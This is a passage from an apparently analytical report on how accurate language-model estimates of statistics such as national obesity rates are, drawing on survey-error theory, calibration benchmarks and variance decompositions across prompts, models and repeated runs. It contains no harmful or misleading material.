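Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. It is zero if the people in the data give the same answers, on average, as the rest of the population.

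Meng used a large academic survey to estimate ρ for Donald Trump's support in 2016, and got about −0.005. He calculated that even a ρ this small would make a sample of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, understate Trump's share by about 2.5 percentage points, because the square root is about 9.9 and σ is about 0.5. A simple random sample of 400 people has the same typical error. The usual formula would give the larger sample a margin of error of less than 0.1 points.

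Random sampling protects against this because it keeps ρ at around 1/√N, which is about 0.00007 for 230 million voters. When people choose whether to take part, nothing keeps ρ that small, and the same small correlation does more harm in a larger population. Meng saw this pattern in the survey, where Trump's actual share tended to lie further from the usual confidence interval in states with more voters.

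*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine. In May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overstated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overstated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos panel with about 1,000 responses a week gave reliable estimates. By Meng's formula, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey would produce a 17-point error. A simple random sample of about ten people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey.

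### Why the largest error changes with the topic

In surveys about benefits, measurement error is probably the largest error. Recipients may forget payments and sometimes have a reason to keep quiet about them, while the surveys start from good address lists and use detailed population figures to correct their weights. In election polls, voters usually know whom they support, but no list of future voters exists, so pollsters have to guess who belongs in the population. In vaccination surveys, the bigger problem was probably that vaccinated people were more willing to take part, since a vaccination is recent and easy to remember, which leaves less room for false reports.

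The ranking also depends on how researchers divide the error. Meyer and Mittag's coverage term measures what remains after weighting, and it could combine two large errors of opposite sign, such as an address list that misses poor households and a higher refusal rate among rich ones. Each would then be larger than the table suggests. Even so, Meyer and Mittag found that measurement error was the largest error for both programmes in all the surveys where they could measure it. The 2026 study separated coverage from refusals and still found that misreporting was the main source of bias.

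### Hypotheses for the charity's pipeline

The ranking of errors from benefit surveys doesn't apply directly to language models, because a model has no welfare payments to hide. Three narrower lessons might apply, and the charity could test each of them if it obtained true obesity rates for some of its countries.

Size doesn't cure bias, so running each prompt 50 times should bring the estimates hardly any closer to the true rates than running it five times. Meng's formula applies to missing answers, not wrong ones. If the models give a figure for every country, *n* equals *N* and the formula gives an error of zero, however bad the figures are. But suppose the models give rates for only 170 of 190 countries, the standard deviation between countries is 10 points, and the correlation between a country's rate and getting an answer is 0.3. Even if every answer were correct, the average of the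 170 would be about 1 point too high.

Second, the response rate is a weak guide to bias. A prompt that forbids refusals could raise the share of calls that return a number to nearly 100%, but the extra answers may be the least accurate. The charity could check this by comparing a model's errors for countries where it answered at once with its errors for countries where it first refused.

Third, only outside records reveal measurement error. Payment records put the true figure for public assistance in New York at about $200 a year per household, but the surveys there put it at $88, $79 and $80. An analyst who had only the surveys might have taken their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Three language models trained on those surveys could agree just as closely on $80.

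## How accurate are the estimates when the truth is known?

The charity has no true rate to check its figure for Peru against, but researchers can ask a model similar questions whose answers they already know. They can then measure the total error from all stages. In the test closest to the charity's table, half of the best models' answers were off by more than about a fifth of the true value. The ranges the models gave around their answers were also much too narrow.

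### Keeping the answers out of the training text

Asking a model for the population of France mostly tests its memory, since thousands of web pages give the number. The charity would learn little from such a test about countries with no good figure. *OpenEstimate* avoids this problem by computing new statistics from raw data. For its harder questions, a program picks conditions at random, such as having diabetes and taking medication for depression. It keeps only the people who meet them all and calculates, say, their mean weight. It discards the result if too few people remain, or if their mean is too close to the mean for everyone. Without that last rule, a model could score well by giving the national average every time.

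A well-informed person could still use reasoning to estimate the mean weight of such a group. The researchers built 178 quantities this way: 74 from NHANES (a US health survey that includes physical examinations), 61 from a database of company finance, and 43 from job listings. Nineteen of the quantities have no conditions attached, so some of those answers may still be in the training text. The "true" values also contain some sampling error.

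### Worth about five people

Each model had to give a probability distribution, with a central estimate and a spread around it. The researchers compared the central estimate with the truth and with the average of five rows drawn at random from the same data, such as five patients or five job listings. Most models' average errors were at least as large as those of the five-row sample.

Five rows contain very little information. If the true obesity rate is 30%, a random sample of five adults has a typical error of about 20 percentage points. If weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the mean weight of five people is typically off by about 9 kg.

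Accuracy varies widely between topics, which the averages don't show. The table shows how often o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, came closer to the truth than a random sample. The last column shows how often combining the model's estimate with 30 rows was more accurate than using the 30 rows alone.

| Topic | Model beats 5 rows | Model beats 30 rows | Model plus 30 rows beats 30 rows alone |
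|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% | 50% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 82% |
| Wages | 37% | 9% | 71% |

In company finance, a larger sample did no better against the model than a smaller one, perhaps because a few enormous companies dominate the averages and a sample of 30 rows often misses them. For wages, the model was a poor substitute for data but a useful addition to it. In health, the model usually beat a five-row sample, but some of its errors were very large, and o4-mini did 17% worse than the sample on a score that penalises both distance from the truth and a misjudged spread.

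The models also tended to overestimate. The true value should fall in the lowest quarter of a well-calibrated distribution 25% of the time, but it fell there more often. In company finance, it also fell in the highest quarter too often, so those distributions were too narrow.

In health, the models' errors were generally smaller when they were more confident and gave a narrower distribution, but this did not hold consistently for wages or company finance. The charity therefore can't rely on the narrowest distributions to find its most accurate figures.

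The researchers then tried to improve the results from GPT-4o and o4-mini by varying the temperature or reasoning effort, the standing instructions, and the way they asked for the distribution (directly, through percentiles, or as a mean and standard deviation). None of these changes made much difference. A large shared error would produce this result, but so would changes that improved some answers and worsened others by as much.

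The other models were o3-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All of them date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are for an earlier generation of models. The smaller Llama misread units so often that the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

### A test that includes obesity rates

In April 2026, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues tested eleven newer models on 400 questions in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They drew 100 questions each from NHANES, job listings, a dataset of personality traits by country, and NCD-RisC, which gives rates of obesity, diabetes and high blood pressure by country, sex and year. The NCD-RisC questions are almost the same as the charity's. Memory is also most likely to help the models on these questions, because anyone can download the country figures.

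The table shows each model's median percentage error, so half of its answers were further off than the figure given. *Effort* is the reasoning-effort setting.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9 | – | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
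| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.8 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | 38.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat (no reasoning) | 45.3 | – | – |

A 23% error on a true rate of 30% is about 7 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 7 points corresponds to a root mean squared error of about 10. The earlier invented example may therefore have been optimistic in using a typical error of 5.8 points for one country.

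Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium helped GPT-5.2 a good deal, but more reasoning did not consistently help across the models. DeepSeek-Reasoner's 5.9% is misleading, because at low effort it answered only about one question in nine, and the ones it answered tended to be easy. A brief trial of web search made the answers worse overall.

The choice of model mattered much more. GPT-4.1's median error was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model. The largest errors are odd, though, and confusion over units could account for some of them. A model that writes 0.27 when the answer key has 27% is wrong by 99%.

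The study's most striking bias was on percentages from NHANES, where the median estimate was 18.0% and the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with someone who answers 50% every time. The models were closer to the truth for 97.5% of conditions that affect under a fifth of people, where 50% is far off, but for only 57.8% of conditions that affect more than half. They conclude that models fall back on low figures when they are unsure about health, but here too, fractions mistaken for percentages would produce much the same pattern.

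Either way, the error is in the opposite direction from the one in *OpenEstimate*, even though both studies used NHANES. The studies tested different models and covered different quantities, which in the earlier study included many averages, such as weight and cholesterol. The charity can't apply a correction from either study to its own table.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Hobor and colleagues asked the models for a 95% interval with every answer. These intervals contained the true value 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort setting. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, Opus's intervals would have to be about 3.5 times as wide to contain the true value 95% of the time. Higher effort widened the intervals but did not make them contain the true value more often. Statistical recalibration can correct much of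 this overconfidence if some true values are available.

Newer models and different questions give better results. Also in April 2026, *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models 1,000 numerical questions about events after their training data ended, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, to keep the answers out of the training text. The models had a tool for searching earlier news and gave 90% intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the truth 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company.

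Both tests included Claude Opus 4.5, so comparing its results shows how much depends on the questions. When Qin and Andriushchenko gave it some background information, its 90% intervals contained the truth 65 to 73% of the time. Its 95% intervals on the population statistics did so far less often, although 95% intervals should contain the truth more often than 90% intervals. More reasoning also helped it this time.

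In their tests, leaving the confidence level out of the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's interval coverage from 75.3% to 68.2%, which suggests the charity should name the level it wants. For most models, coverage also fell from over 80% for true values between 1 and 10 to under 65% for values over 100,000. Asking how many people are obese, instead of what percentage, could therefore produce less reliable intervals.

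Asking a model for a higher confidence level may not make its intervals contain the true value more often. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the requested confidence level was 90%, 59% when it was 95%, and 64% when it was 99%. The researchers suggest that a model works from a narrow range of plausible values that leaves out the extremes.

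GPT-4o-mini may have more information about its uncertainty than its stated intervals convey. When Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to different possible answers, the intervals contained the truth 85 to 90% of the time, which was still too low for the 95% and 99% levels.

Unreliable intervals remain a problem in much newer models, even when they have data to analyse. *CausalDS* (2026) tested AI agents on supplied datasets, with three attempts at each problem. Their central estimates hardly changed between attempts, but their intervals varied. On the harder of two exams, GPT-6 Astra's average penalty for bad intervals was 1.5 counting only the best attempt at each problem and 121 counting only the worst. The difference arose because a few intervals were very far from the true value. Claude Fable 5.1 was steadier, with penalties of 1.5 and 2.8.

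### Giving the model related results

Models make smaller errors when they have closely related figures to work from. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise. It replaced the experts with a language model answering as five different specialists. Its accuracy tests used a single round and averaged the five answers.

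Lorenz and Fritz had a model estimate the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one rate, showed the model the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing one. The charity would be doing the same if it gave a model the obesity rates of every other country and asked for Peru's.

In this study from February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the visible rates. The correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well, but Llama 4 Maverick was off by 10.8 points on one of the sets.

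The overall correlation on BountyBench makes the models' estimates look better than they are, because the benchmark contains three kinds of task of very different difficulty. Using the average for each kind as the estimate produces a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the correlation between the models' estimates and the truth averaged only 0.71. The ranges were again unreliable, and contained the true rate between 39% and 80% of the time.

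Supplied evidence can also mislead. In a separate exercise on ransomware, where no true values exist, the researchers wanted the average payment by victims who pay. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. But in both panels, four of the five simulated experts started from 30% of $550,000, or about $165,000. Clearer wording brought every starting estimate to within 6% of $550,000. The original wording caused a specification error, and averaging the five answers would have kept most of it.

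### Recall or inference?

Lorenz and Fritz checked whether the models were reproducing published scores from memory. For Cybench, the one set of tasks that was public before the models' training data ended, they asked the models for each agent's success rate without showing any other results. GPT-5.1's average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points and Opus 4.1's from 4.9 to 13.4. When they showed the other results but counted only agents whose scores appeared after the training data ended, the errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, so memory of the scores can't explain most of the accuracy.

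The estimates still depended on what the model remembered about the agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one set and to −0.22 and −0.40 on the other two. (Guessing the average of the visible rates would produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high rate lowers that average.) With the names restored, one simulated expert used what the model had learned about the agents to place GPT-4o between two visible results. It reasoned that GPT-4o was probably weaker than a model that scored 38% and clearly stronger than one that scored 22.5%, and estimated about 30%.

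In November 2026, *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) tested current models without those visible results. Claude Opus 5.5 received the name of an AI system, some sample questions from a benchmark and eight worked examples, nearly always from other benchmarks. It then estimated the share of the benchmark's questions that the system would answer correctly. Its root mean squared error was 17 points on one group of benchmarks and 13 on another, compared with 20 and 25 for always guessing 50%. Marking four to eight of the system's own answers would have been about as informative, though the lower figure is very uncertain.

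This seems similar to the five rows in *OpenEstimate*. But an AI system's test score and the average weight of a group of patients are very different things to estimate, so the similarity doesn't mean that models haven't improved since 2025.

Three current models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, were better at ranking systems than at giving exact scores. They picked the stronger of two systems 77 to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for always picking the newer system. Almost all of Opus 5.5's advantage came from the system's name. On benchmarks released after its training data ended, its lead over picking the newer system shrank to 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Shan and colleagues caution that newer systems are also harder to rank by other methods.

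The difference between Hobor and colleagues' results and Lorenz and Fritz's cannot all be credited to the supplied evidence, because the studies also used different models and quantities, and one measured errors as a percentage of the true value while the other used percentage points. The Cybench comparison is better evidence because the models and scores stayed the same. But AI agents that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which makes a missing score fairly easy to estimate. Obesity rates may not follow such a consistent pattern, and the charity has few reliable rates to supply.

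A model can also estimate a figure after replying that it can't recall it. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) asked three models for the published results of named surveys, allowed "unknown" as a reply, and got that reply in all 180 calls. When a new prompt required their best recollection, two of the models gave figures that were off by about 7 points on average, slightly less than their errors of 7.7 and 8.8 points with a neutral request for an estimate. They may have recalled a national figure and adjusted it, which would combine recall and inference.

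Models may also fail to recall figures that have been published. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on facts about 54 African countries. The model answered more than 95% of the questions about culture and politics correctly, but only 26.0% of those about official statistics. It did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census than on questions about figures from 2024, although the census results had been available for far longer. Even if a health ministry has published its country's obesity rate, the charity can't assume that the models learned it.

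## How much do prompts, models and repeated runs each contribute?

The tests against known values measured an answer's total error but did not separate the effects of the wording, the model and random variation between runs. The charity can measure those three effects even without true obesity rates, because it asked every model about every quantity in both wordings, five times each. In similar published studies, repeated runs usually added little to the uncertainty of an average, and the choice of model often added more. The share due to prompt wording ranged from under 0.5% to about half, largely because the studies measured different things.

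### Splitting the variance

The standard method is *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. It estimates how much a score would change under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable, such as a different examiner marking the same essay. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to language models.

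To separate the contributions of prompts, models and repeated runs, the researcher needs a *crossed* design, in which every item is run with every combination of prompt and model more than once. The researcher then fits a *mixed model*, a type of regression that can treat the chosen prompts and models as draws from a larger set. It estimates a variance component for each term of the error model that varies within the pipeline.

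Suppose two models each answer two prompts about two countries, and each call runs twice. The table shows invented obesity rates, in per cent.

| Country | Model A, prompt 1 | Model A, prompt 2 | Model B, prompt 1 | Model B, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 18, 20 | 20, 22 | 28, 30 | 30, 32 |
| Chile | 32, 34 | 34, 36 | 34, 36 | 36, 38 |

These numbers are regular enough to analyse by hand, though a mixed model would reduce some of the results slightly to allow for run noise. The two runs in each cell are 2 points apart, which gives a sample variance of 2, so the run component is 2. The averages for the two prompts, 29 and 31, are also 2 points apart, so the prompt component is 2 as well.

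The two models' averages are 27 and 33, which have a variance of 18, but some of that variance can arise because the gap between the models differs by country. Model B is 10 points higher than model A for Peru and only 2 points higher for Chile. If the gap were 6 points in both countries, each of the four country-and-model averages would move by 2 points. The squares of those four changes add up to 16, which is the country-by-model component. An interaction of this size would by itself produce a variance of 16 ÷ 2 = 8 between two models' averages over two countries. Subtracting 8 from 18 leaves 10 for the model component. The country averages of 25 and 35 have a variance of 50, and subtracting the same 8 leaves 42 for the country component.

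The charity wants the country component because it contains the real difference between Peru and Chile. It also contains any error that every model, prompt and run shares for one of those countries, and the mixed model can't separate that error from the real difference.

How much the other components matter depends on how the charity uses its table. If it only ranks countries, a model that is 6 points too high everywhere doesn't affect the order, but a model that is too high only for Peru could. Kishore calls the components that can change the order *relative* error. *Absolute* error also includes shifts that move every answer together, which the charity needs to count if it publishes actual rates.

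Two models are far too few to estimate the model component reliably. In Kishore's simulated example with three models, the estimated model component is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. The estimate for the interaction between models and items is much more precise, at 0.15 with an interval from 0.13 to 0.19, because it draws on 120 items. The charity's 190 countries should likewise give a good estimate of how much its models disagree about particular countries, but three models and two wordings can give only a rough idea of the general model and prompt effects.

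### Safety judges and exam questions

Solomon Messing applies this method to several tasks in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In the safety ratings described earlier, differences between the three judging models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the way those differences changed from item to item accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items within the same category of hazard added 20.8%.

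Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the judges contributed 12.4%. Rewording raised some judges' scores and lowered others', and the changes nearly cancelled on average. The charity could miss the same pattern if it looked only at the average effect of its two wordings.

The judges' large share of the variance doesn't depend on one odd model. Judge-related terms together made up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one of the three judge models. However, 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly on the few borderline cases. Judges may differ less on tasks with clearer answers.

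Messing's second test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers many subjects and has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for 79.9% of the variance of the average score, question-by-model differences for 10.5%, and the models themselves for 6.7%. Three prompt terms, including interactions, together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

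Because the charity has its full list of countries, it would leave out the component for differences between items. Without that component, the prompt terms make up about 13% of what remains on MMLU.

### Why more data can make an interval worse

An ordinary confidence interval leaves out error from the choice of prompt and model, and this omission matters more as the number of items grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI replies and vote for the better one. Three models judged every match under five prompts. Messing built 95% intervals from one model and one prompt at a time, as an analyst with a single setup would. The intervals contained the target value about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

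As with the larger telephone surveys, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, here the average for one judge and one prompt. When Messing added the judge and prompt components to the calculation, interval coverage stayed at 95% or above. Coverage was measured against the average over all three judges and five prompts, not the human votes. The failure of the narrower intervals therefore shows only how poorly one setup represents the others, and excludes any error they all share.

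Coverage falls quickly as more districts are sampled. Suppose the charity wanted a worldwide average over districts and asked one model about a random sample of them, with one wording and one run, and the variance components were the same as for Peru and Chile. Answers for different districts would have a variance of 42 + 16 + 2 = 60. The ordinary interval would be based on 60 divided by the number of districts, which leaves out the 12 that comes from the choice of model and prompt. The 95% interval would contain the average over all acceptable models and prompts about 74% of the time with 10 districts, but only about 33% of the time with 100.

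Intervals based only on repeated runs can be narrower still. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 computer tasks, and its leaderboard calculates intervals from reruns of those same tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The charity would make the same mistake as the leaderboard if it calculated a margin of error from its five runs alone.

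### Larger shares for wording and runs

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that prompts affected the originality of answers almost as much as the choice of model did. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each combination. An automated system scored each answer's originality. Prompts accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality, models for 40.9%, the interaction between the two for 12.1% and repeated runs for 10.6%.

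For the number of ideas in an answer, the prompts' share fell to 4.2%, while models accounted for 51.3% and runs for 33.7%. The drop isn't surprising, because several of the prompts encouraged creativity and none was designed to change the number of ideas. Only four of the ten were minor variations, such as a paraphrase or spelling mistakes. The others included a creative persona, a worked example and advice on avoiding obvious answers, so the prompts differed much more than the charity's two ways of asking for an obesity rate.

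In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from several standard tests in ways that should not change the correct answer, using typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, personas and paraphrases. For most of the models with downloadable weights, these changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. The share was lower for the two commercial models, but more than about a quarter.

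These figures are upper bounds because the researchers ran each version only once, so an answer that would have changed anyway on a second run counts as an effect of the wording. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level change, such as adding typos, lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. The charity's prompts contain no typos, so the paraphrase result is more relevant. The worst paraphrase had a larger effect on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, lowering its accuracy by 5.7 points.

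Repeated runs can matter more when the result is itself a measure of spread. Collodel (2025), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, had a model play 30 financial traders, who read the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference and forecast interest rates. The study used the standard deviation of their forecasts as a measure of disagreement in the market. Its reliability over R runs was:

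reliability = variance between conferences ÷ (variance between conferences + run variance ÷ R)

Reliability was between 0.1 and 0.5 with one run, depending on the interest rate, and averaged 0.75 with ten. The model generated new traders for each run, which probably made the results less stable than direct estimates would be.

A small run component can also be misleading. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that repeats explained only 0.6% of the variance in its comparison of models on reasoning tests, and 1.2% in its comparison of prompting methods. But a repeat effect there means that one whole pass through a test scores higher than another. If a model gets question 5 right and question 9 wrong on the first pass, then does the opposite on the second, its total score stays the same. Such changes are counted in the unexplained part, which was about a quarter of the variance.

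### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The table compares the main results. A dash means the study did not vary that factor or did not report it separately. The rows don't add up to 100 because the table leaves out some interactions.

| Study and result | Items | Models | Prompts | Items by models | Runs | Variance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety | 20.8% | 43.8% | under 0.5% | 16.7% | under 0.5% | The average score |
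| Messing, MMLU | 79.9% | 6.7% | 2.7%, with interactions | 10.5% | under 0.5% | The average score |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | – | 40.9% | 36.4% | – | 10.6% | Single answers |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | – | 51.3% | 4.2% | – | 33.7% | Single answers |
| Romanou and colleagues, most open-weight models | About half | – | About half, including runs | – | – | Single answers |

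The last column makes a large difference because averaging shrinks some components far more than others. For the components in the Peru and Chile example, the next table compares each one's share of the variance of a single answer with its share of the variance of a 190-country mean based on two models, two prompts and two runs. Like Messing's analysis, it treats the items as a sample from a larger set.

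| Component | Size | Share for a single answer | Share for the mean of 190 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 42 | 58% | 4% |
| Model | 10 | 14% | 80% |
| Prompt | 2 | 3% | 16% |
| Country by model | 16 | 22% | 1% |
| Run | 2 | 3% | 0% |

The model share rises from 14% to 80% between the two columns, even though the models are the same. The interaction almost disappears from the mean, but it would be the largest source of error in the figure for Peru.

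This helps to explain why two studies of MMLU seem to disagree. Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance on that test to changes in the input, while Messing attributes 2.7% to prompts. Messing's figure is for an average over four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. This averaging reduces run noise by a factor of 4 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 288 relative to the variance between questions. Romanou and colleagues don't divide any of their variance components in this way, and their input changes include typos.

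The shares also depend on which factors a study includes. Haase and colleagues used a single task, so their model component combines general differences between models with differences in how well each model does on the plastic bottle task. In the example, an analysis of Peru alone would likewise combine general differences between models with differences specific to Peru, and would attribute 93% of the variance to the models.

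*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) attributes 22% of the variance in ratings of work tasks to the prompt. But one of its four prompts asked how resistant a task was to AI, the reverse of what the other three asked, and this change of question may account for much of the 22%.

Two studies that each compare three models can reach very different answers about how much the choice of model matters. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored how easily AI could learn the tasks in US occupations, and its main model's scores had correlations of about 0.97 with those of the two other models. The paper also cites work by Yin and colleagues, who used different models and a different scoring guide on the same list of tasks. Their three models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

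### Studies closer to numerical estimates

Most of these results come from ratings or tests, whose answers fall on a short scale or are either right or wrong. An obesity rate can take many more values, and a mix-up of units can make it wrong by a factor of 100. The percentages therefore shouldn't be used as forecasts for the charity's table. A study of a Brazilian exam is closer to the charity's case, because its models produced numbers that the researchers could check.

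In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026), ten models estimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. They were given up to eight kinds of prompt. The official difficulty values came from real students' results.

Changing the prompt moved the estimates considerably. For a typical question, the standard deviation across prompts was 0.58 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.60 for GPT-4o. For several models, switching prompts changed the overall accuracy as much as switching models did. These prompts differed from one another more than the charity's do, since some added a persona, scored examples or step-by-step reasoning.

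All ten models also underestimated how difficult the questions were. On average, estimates from OpenAI's o3 were about 3 points too low, GPT-4o's about 1.8, and the other models' about 1. Adding a constant to every estimate reduced o3's root mean squared error from 3.53 to 1.80, so constant bias made up about three-quarters of its mean squared error. For DeepSeek-R1, it made up only about a seventh.

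Brant and colleagues did not fit a variance-component model. Its model component would have included the differences between o3 and the other language models, but no component would have included the underestimate of about one point that all ten shared. Some of that underestimate may be a specification error, because the models had to guess how the researchers had converted official difficulty to a 10-point scale. Always guessing the average difficulty gave a root mean squared error of 1.19, and no model did better, even with its best prompt.

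*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) had no true values, but it separated more sources of variation. Nine models estimated the probability that generative AI could save at least a quarter of the time a task takes, for 1,100 combinations of task and occupation in Britain. The table shows how consistently two sets of ratings ordered these combinations when one thing changed, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.

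| What changed | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Model version, Google | 0.75 |
| Company | 0.76 |

Repeated runs mattered least. Switching to a new version of a Google model changed the order about as much as switching to a different company's model. The prompt result comes from only one model, so it may not apply to the others. Across all nine models, differences between models accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and 72% of that quarter was specific to particular combinations of model, task and occupation, much like model B being especially high for Peru.

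The models' scores differed much more in level than in rank order. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Henseke and colleagues therefore use only the rank of each job in their later analysis. The charity can't rely on ranks alone if it has to publish obesity rates, so it needs to examine the model component more closely than they do.

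### Agreement without accuracy

A generalizability study can give excellent results for a biased pipeline. Kishore shows this with simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English. Kishore built in a bias that made every model, but no human rater, give higher scores to longer texts. The models' average score still correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and met the usual standards for agreement. The bias became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text.

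The mixed model counted the bias as part of the real differences between texts. Similarly, if all the charity's models overstated obesity in poor countries, that error would become part of the country component. The models would look more reliable because they would agree on larger differences between countries.

Estimates can be stable across repeated runs and still be clearly biased. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Llama's results were consistent across random seeds, but its predictions for 125 countries had an average bias of 4.9 percentage points.

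To measure the shared error alongside the other components, researchers would have to ask every model about every real-world quantity with every prompt, repeat each combination several times, and compare every answer with the truth. No published study appears to have done all of this. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) included prompts, models and 100 forecasting questions in a mixed-effects model of accuracy, but focused on the average effect of each prompt.

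The closest study is *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), in which sixteen models rated the teaching in transcripts of US primary-school mathematics lessons, using several prompts and seven rating tasks. Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned, then split the variation in squared error among models, prompts, tasks and transcripts.

Models contributed a median share of 7%, prompts 2% and the interaction between them 2%, although the prompt share was very uncertain and could have been as high as 58%. Interactions involving particular transcripts contributed much more. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another than with trained experts' ratings. Counting only the cases where three models agreed often worsened the match with student learning.

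Even this analysis leaves out constant bias, the quantity the charity most needs to know. Hardy and Kim removed any such bias by standardising the scores first. They also explained why the squared error was larger in some cases than in others, but not why it was large on average. If every rating had missed by the same amount, their method would have found no variation to explain.

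## When does prompt wording bias an estimate?

Averaging over several wordings of the same question works well because some push the answer up and others push it down. But a prompt can also change the quantity, unit or form of the answer, which may move every estimate in the same direction. Suppose ten wordings each shift the charity's figure for a country by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their average is typically off by about 0.3 points, and adding wordings would reduce that error further. Now suppose three of the ten are about self-reported obesity, which is 3 points below the measured rate. The average falls by 0.9 points, and it would fall just as far with 100 wordings if 30 of them were about self-reported obesity.

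### Small changes in surveys of people

In the General Social Survey, answers about spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" have differed for decades. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, compared 11 pairs of wordings across 15 surveys with about 29,300 people. Each person heard one version, chosen at random. The table shows how the share who said the country spends "too little" differed between the two wordings.

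| Standard wording | Alternative | Standard minus alternative (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |

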